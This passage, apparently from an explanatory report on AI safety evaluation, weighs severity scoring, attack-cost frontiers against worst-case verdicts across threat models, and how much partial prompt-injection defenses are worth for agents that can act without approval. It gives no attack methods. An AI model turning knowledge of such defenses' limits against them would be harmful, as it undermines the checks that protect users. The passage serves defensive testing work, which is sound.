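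The scores are better for finding such gaps than for estimating risk. The definition doesn't specify how quickly the probability falls with cost, and a five-point severity scale treats a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a minor harm. A minor harm with a 90% chance of happening therefore scores higher (0.9) than a catastrophe with a 10% chance (0.5). *SciHazard* (2026), which scores answers to dangerous scientific questions, has a similar limit because it multiplies a severity from 1 to 5 by a factor between ¼ and 1 for how usable and how new the information is. Measuring harm in deaths or dollars, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes for each type of harm, avoids this problem but requires estimates that are much harder to make.

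### Which threat models need which result

A frontier is most useful when attackers have limited budgets, the developer can detect and patch attacks, and no single success is disastrous. A worst-case verdict is more useful when any of these conditions is far from being met.

| Threat model | More useful result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or spam through a hosted model | Frontier | Attackers need a profit, and patches limit reuse |
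| Novices who need months of help from a hosted model | Frontier, with an estimate of their persistence | Delay can cancel the model's benefit to them |
| A general claim that a new defense stops an attack | Worst-case verdict | One adaptive attack refutes it |
| An agent that could do irreversible damage | Worst-case verdict | One success is enough |
| A model with published weights | Worst-case verdict | The developer can't patch copies, ban users or limit queries |
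| A well-funded state | Worst-case verdict at that state's budget | Ordinary costs don't deter it |

The value of a defense that makes prompt injection harder but not impossible depends on what the AI system can do without approval. A defense that stops most attackers is valuable for an email assistant that can only draft replies for its user to check, but it may not be enough for one that can transfer money without approval.

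A worst-case verdict also needs a stated budget, because an attacker with unlimited resources could break almost anything, including encryption. In practice, it is a test at the high-budget end of the frontier. Testers who have run it will usually also have data on lower-budget attacks, and those data become important when every available system fails, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If a single success would be catastrophic, though, choosing the system that took longest to break doesn't solve the problem. The developer then has to limit what a successful attacker can do, for example by removing the agent's permission to act alone or by not releasing the dangerous ability.
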